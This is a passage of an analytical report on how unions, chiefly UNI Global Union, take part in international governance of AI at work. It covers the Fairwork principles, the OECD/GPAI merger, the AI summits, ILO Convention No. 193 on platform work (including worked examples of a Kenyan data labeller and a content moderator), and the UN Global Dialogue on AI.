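In their annual report for 2022, the experts asked governments to consider how to ensure "participation and co-determination" when employers adopt AI. Their main recommendation was that governments work more closely with them and adopt some of their projects. Governments were evidently not yet that involved, and the future of the fair work principles depended heavily on Fairwork.

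### From principles to ratings

Fairwork planned to apply the principles by publicly rating employers, as it already did with digital platforms. Its researchers study a company, score it against fixed standards and discuss possible improvements with its managers. By the project's own count, this had led 33 platforms to make over 100 changes in workers' favour by 2022. A poor score can embarrass a company or give a union something to use in negotiations, but the company can ignore it. Cant and colleagues insisted that voluntary compliance was no substitute for law.

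The researchers revised the principles after two detailed studies of workplaces. People in both studies repeatedly raised basic matters, so the new version gave more attention to pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, according to the OECD's *AI for Fair Work* (2025). The version Fairwork (2025) has used since 10 November 2025 begins with pay. Employers must take steps to ensure that workers receive at least the local minimum wage, or the wage in a sectoral collective agreement if that is higher, for all the hours they work.

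This change supports the point, often made by unions in debates about AI ethics, that a worker who is underpaid or lacks a secure contract may gain little from a good explanation of an algorithm. The new emphasis also makes compliance easier to check, since an inspector can more easily compare a payslip with the minimum wage than judge whether an explanation was clear. However, two workplaces are a small basis for a general standard.

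### The merger with the OECD's AI work

GPAI and the OECD combined their work on AI in July 2024. Unions gained a place on the Council and observer status in the Plenary, where they have no vote. Under the 2022 terms, the Council's members were governments and the EU, and it could invite others only as observers.

The new arrangement recognises unions as organisations, which the old system of individual experts did not. A union representative can now be expected to put forward an agreed union position and report back to the unions. UNI benefits indirectly, since it works with the OECD through TUAC. Unions have no vote in the Plenary, which leaves them in much the same position as in the rest of the OECD's AI work.

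### The AI summits

Unions have less of a voice at the international AI summits than in either body, since their leaders can speak only if the host invites them. The first two summits, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, focused on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It is unclear whether UNI made a statement on either summit.

The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 gave more attention to employment. Hoffman joined a panel there and repeated the case for bargaining that she had made at the OECD the year before.

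In Paris, more than 70 employers signed a pledge on AI at work that covers bargaining, training and supply chains. These are among UNI's concerns, and a union whose employer signed can quote the pledge when it asks for talks. However, the pledge is much weaker than a collective agreement. If a company has agreed with a union to retrain staff before replacing them with a chatbot, the union can usually enforce that clause through a grievance procedure or a court. A company that breaks the same promise in a public pledge mainly risks its reputation, and that risk is small unless somebody checks whether it complies.

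India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Whether UNI took part in it is also unclear.

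## The ILO and the United Nations

Unions have more formal power at the ILO than in any other international body that deals with AI, because workers' delegates vote on the final text of its standards. On 12 June 2026, they helped adopt Convention No. 193, the first binding international standard on work through digital platforms. UNI had urged the ILO to act on platform work, but other union bodies led the campaign and the negotiations. The Convention covers many people who label data for AI, but probably not the typical content moderator at an outsourcing firm or most of the service workers UNI represents.

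### How the ILO makes a convention

The International Labour Conference, a yearly meeting of the ILO's 187 member states in Geneva, adopts the organisation's conventions. Each state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate. Delegates vote independently, so a workers' delegate can vote against their own government.

The Conference usually takes two sessions to adopt a new standard. The ILO's Governing Body, an executive council of governments, employers and workers, put platform work on the agenda in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The three groups negotiated in June 2025, when the Conference chose to pursue a binding convention, and again in June 2026, when they settled the wording. Adoption requires two-thirds of the votes cast.

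A convention binds only the states that ratify it. No. 193 comes into force 12 months after the second ratification, so it cannot apply anywhere before June 2027. The ILO's constitution requires every member to submit a new convention to its parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year, but the member may then decline to ratify it.

A global union federation attends as an observer and has no vote in this process. Its leaders can address the full Conference, and it can advise the Workers' Group, where the workers' delegates agree on a common position. An official of a UNI affiliate can vote only as a country's workers' delegate.

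### Who led the unions, and what UNI did

Amanda Brown, from the British Trades Union Congress (TUC) delegation, led the Workers' Group in the negotiations, according to the TUC's *A global breakthrough for platform workers*. Social Europe's *Shaping the Future of Digital Work* presents a complete draft convention that the ITUC and ILAW, a network of workers' lawyers, had commissioned before the first round. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), UNI's counterpart for transport, had campaigned for more than eight years, according to the ITF's *Historic victory for platform workers*.

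UNI's best-documented contribution is a speech Hoffman gave to the Conference in June 2025, during the first round. UNI Global Union's *UNI GS at ILC* (2025) has the full text. She congratulated the ILO on its efforts to make progress on platforms, called the status quo unacceptable and said the organisation had a responsibility to move forward. She also repeated her case for negotiating over technology, but did not propose wording for the new standard.

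Hoffman described UNI's members as "the lucky ones", with formal employment and a collective agreement, on "a shrinking island in a rising sea". In that sea she included the informal platform workers who label data for AI. She spoke separately of content moderators, saying that technology companies contract out their work and then "wash their hands of responsibility".

It is unclear whether UNI had officials at the 2026 session or commented on the vote. AI data workers and content moderators were among the dozens of platform workers who came to Geneva, according to ICCR, an American coalition of investors that helps to run a network of grassroots platform workers' groups. Other global union federations spoke at the session. Education International's *International Labour Conference* (2026) reports that José Olivera, a Uruguayan teachers' leader, addressed the Conference for the teachers'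 federation and complained that the ILO Director-General's report on AI never used the word "teacher".

### What the Convention requires

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as a company or person that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at a client's request. The work can be online or in a particular place, such as a taxi or a private home. The Convention covers both employed and self-employed platform workers, in the formal and informal economies. A state may exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers where special problems arise, but it must consult unions and employers first and give the ILO its reasons.

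The text's rules apply to "automated systems", and it never mentions artificial intelligence. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* says that these systems include those that use AI.

States must require a platform to tell workers, before it engages them, that it uses automated systems to monitor or evaluate work or to make decisions about it. The platform must also explain how far these systems affect working conditions or access to work. It must give workers' representatives the same information. It does not have to reveal which data the software uses or how much weight each factor carries.

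If a worker requests it, a platform must explain in writing any significant automated decision that harms the worker's working arrangements and access to work. The worker can also request a review, but only of decisions that withhold money due to them, suspend or close their account, or end their engagement. A platform whose software steadily offers a courier worse jobs could therefore owe the courier an explanation but not a review.

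States must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in both procedures. The TUC cites the labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano, who reads this as ruling out a purely automated review. An analysis in Bot Populi, an online magazine on digital justice, warns that a platform might still let an employee rubber-stamp the software's decision. Both readings are plausible, because the Convention requires a person to take part but does not specify how much time or authority that person needs. This leaves room for the failures of human oversight that Cant and colleagues described. The TUC's own summary uses the phrase "meaningful" human involvement, which is stronger than the "appropriate" involvement that governments accepted.

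The provisions on bargaining are general. States must respect and promote freedom of association and "the effective recognition of the right to collective bargaining" in the platform economy, and they may use collective agreements to implement the Convention. Platforms must use automated systems consistently with these rights, but no article obliges them to negotiate, or even consult, before introducing or changing an algorithm. A delivery company could tell a union about its new rating system, refuse to discuss it, and still comply with the disclosure rule.

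### The objections of employers and the United States

An official of Public Services International writes in Bot Populi's *Can the New ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* that the employers' spokesperson regularly opposed or tried to amend articles that created positive duties. Employers wanted states to apply the principles "according to national law and practice", which the official took to mean that governments could carry on as before. Human Rights Watch similarly reports that employers and a few governments argued for more flexible and less prescriptive rules, while workers and most governments wanted stronger ones.

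The sharpest conflict was over a proposal in the 2025 talks to give workers and their representatives access to the source code behind a platform's algorithms. According to the same official, American employers were so angry that they urged their government to stay in the ILO just to oppose it. The proposal failed, and the final text instead directs states to protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information".

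Unions replied that employers had long used secrecy to resist scrutiny. Nineteenth-century British factory owners called the factory floor private property, and asbestos companies treated their health studies as trade secrets. An ILO convention already entitles workers' representatives to adequate information on safety. The official argued that unions need the same right for algorithms, because without it they cannot detect underpayment or discrimination, or bargain effectively.

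The comparison is persuasive for information about how a system treats workers, but less so for its code. Competitors could copy the code, and few couriers could read it, as UNI had acknowledged in 2017. A list of the factors that lower a driver's rating would be more useful, and the lack of any duty to provide one hurts unions more than the lack of access to the code. Spain does require companies to give workers' representatives the parameters and rules behind their algorithms, but unions and labour inspectors have made little use of the law because they lack the expertise.

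The Conference adopted the Convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Bot Populi reports that two governments, the United States and New Zealand, voted against and that 14 abstained, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Since each government has two votes, at least four of the eight votes against must have come from employers' or workers' delegates, most likely employers. Human Rights Watch lists Australia as voting in favour, but Bot Populi lists it as abstaining.

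Delegates ran out of time to discuss a Recommendation, a non-binding companion text with more detailed guidance. The Conference left the Governing Body to decide the next step. Unions want the Recommendation to call for an explanation of a system's purpose and logic before a platform uses it and after every update, which would fill much of the gap in the disclosure rule.

In *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, Littler, an American law firm that represents employers, considers ratification by the United States unlikely but expects dozens of other countries to ratify. The TUC says that courts and governments sometimes use unratified conventions to interpret existing rights.

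### A data labeller and a content moderator

Suppose a woman in Kenya labels street photographs for a carmaker through a website. The website's software offers her tasks, checks her answers and pays her for each image it accepts. The company that runs the website is a digital labour platform, and she is a platform worker even if her contract classifies her as self-employed.

If Kenya ratified the Convention, the company would have to tell her, before she started, that software would judge her work. If the software closed her account, she could ask for a written explanation and a review. Her position would be weaker if it rejected 200 images and withheld the payment, because the right to a review concerns an "amount due", and the company could argue that under its terms it owed nothing for rejected work. Bot Populi's analysis adds that a state might give the self-employed less, because the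 article on explanation and review takes a worker's employment status into account.

She would be entitled to the minimum wage only if she were legally an employee. Kenya would have to judge that mainly by the facts of how she worked and was paid. It would also have to "give consideration" to a minimum for the self-employed. She would keep these rights even if the platform's home country voted against the Convention, because a ratifying state must protect platform workers in its own territory. But the rights could be difficult to enforce against a company with no office in Kenya.

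Suppose a man in the same city works as a salaried employee of an outsourcing firm, reviewing violent videos for a social media company. The company is a digital *labour* platform only if it organises work in the way the Convention describes, even though people call it a platform. If it only buys moderation from the firm, the Convention probably doesn't cover him.

The rules on intermediaries would not necessarily change this. An intermediary supplies workers to a digital labour platform, directly or through a chain of subcontractors, and a ratifying state must divide the responsibilities between the platform and the intermediary. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* concludes that platforms cannot use intermediaries to escape the rules. That would help the moderator if a labour platform took the order from the social media company and passed it to his employer. If there is no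 such platform in the chain, his employer is an ordinary contractor, not an intermediary.

Human Rights Watch is right that the Convention covers content moderation, but the clear case is a moderator who receives tasks through a labour platform. A union could argue that the Convention also covers moderators at an outsourcing firm. The firm organises paid work at a client's request, and its software may decide which videos each moderator sees, which comes close to the literal definition of a platform. But the same reading would cover many call centres, and governments are unlikely to have intended that in a treaty on the platform economy.

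The Convention therefore does most for the people Hoffman described as being in the rising sea. The labeller would gain a right to an explanation but might have no minimum wage. The moderator may already have a minimum wage and an employee's other rights, but the Convention would probably not entitle him to an explanation if software marked him down. The call-centre agents described earlier are in the same position. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* raises this inequality and uses the OECD's survey to show how common such software is in ordinary firms. UNI still has to win the missing protections through national law or bargaining.

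### UNI's work on data workers

The ILO also holds sectoral meetings, at which governments, employers and unions discuss a single industry and adopt non-binding conclusions. IndustriALL, the global union federation for manufacturing, mining and energy, initiated one on AI in manufacturing in April 2026 and brought union experts from eight countries. The meeting's conclusions were due to go to the Governing Body that November. It is unclear whether UNI has sought a similar meeting on AI in services.

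UNI spoke for data workers in March 2026 at a webinar held by the ILO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. The webinar followed up the Paris and New Delhi AI summits. According to *How AI is already reshaping working conditions* (Kleshcheva, 2026), Ben Richards of UNI said that wherever the federation spoke to content moderators and data labellers, they described "extreme pressure, constant monitoring, low wages and mental health harms".

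A union gathered that testimony, and Richards did not estimate how common the conditions are. Kleshcheva adds similar cases from India. According to a media report, one woman watched hundreds of videos a day that included sexual violence and people dying. Recruits often do not know what they will have to review, and many sign agreements that forbid them to discuss the work even with their families. This secrecy also makes it harder for a union to learn about bad conditions and for colleagues to organise against them.

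Richards said UNI was building a global alliance of content moderators and promoting protocols for safe work, based on the right to organise and bargain. These efforts could help outsourced moderators more directly than the Convention. An alliance can connect staff who work for the same technology company through different contractors, and a union can ask each contractor to accept the protocols in a collective agreement. But an employer can ignore the protocols if no agreement or law requires them.

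### The UN's Global Dialogue on AI

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, under a mandate from the UN General Assembly. It had more than 4,200 participants, including representatives of more than 170 countries, according to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). Unlike the Labour Conference, it was a forum for discussion, and unions had no vote or reserved seats.

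Unions could contribute in writing or seek a place among the non-government participants. The organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) shows that governments had two hours in the opening plenary debate and all other groups together had one.

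The ITUC made a joint submission in April with ILAW and two campaign groups, Foxglove and Derechos Digitales, but UNI did not sign it. Derechos Digitales' *Joint Submission to the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for a formal consensus that AI must create decent jobs and promote respect for fundamental rights at work. Under its proposals, employers would have to bargain before introducing an AI system and again before changing it significantly. Workers would know when AI was making decisions about hiring, discipline or dismissal, and could appeal to a human. Employers could not sell workers' data or use it against their interests.

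These demands go well beyond the Convention that the ILO adopted two months later, especially on bargaining, and they apply to ordinary workplaces as well as platforms. The submission also identifies two practical problems. When a purchased system is biased, the employer can blame the supplier while the supplier says the employer misused it, so nobody is clearly liable to the worker. And a human may review a gig worker's suspension only after the worker has lost a day's pay. The Convention's right to a review "without unreasonable delay" does not solve the second problem, because it does not require a platform to keep the account open in the meantime.

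Delegates at the Dialogue discussed a preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which warned that AI could displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital. The ITUC and Education International welcomed this but found too little on working conditions, social dialogue and collective bargaining, according to Education International's *New United Nations report reveals need for stronger international oversight* (2026). In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil-society coalitions said participants had few opportunities to engage directly with governments, and asked the organisers to ensure the effective participation of workers' organisations, among other groups.

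It is unclear whether UNI attended or made its own submission. UNI will have another opportunity when the Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.
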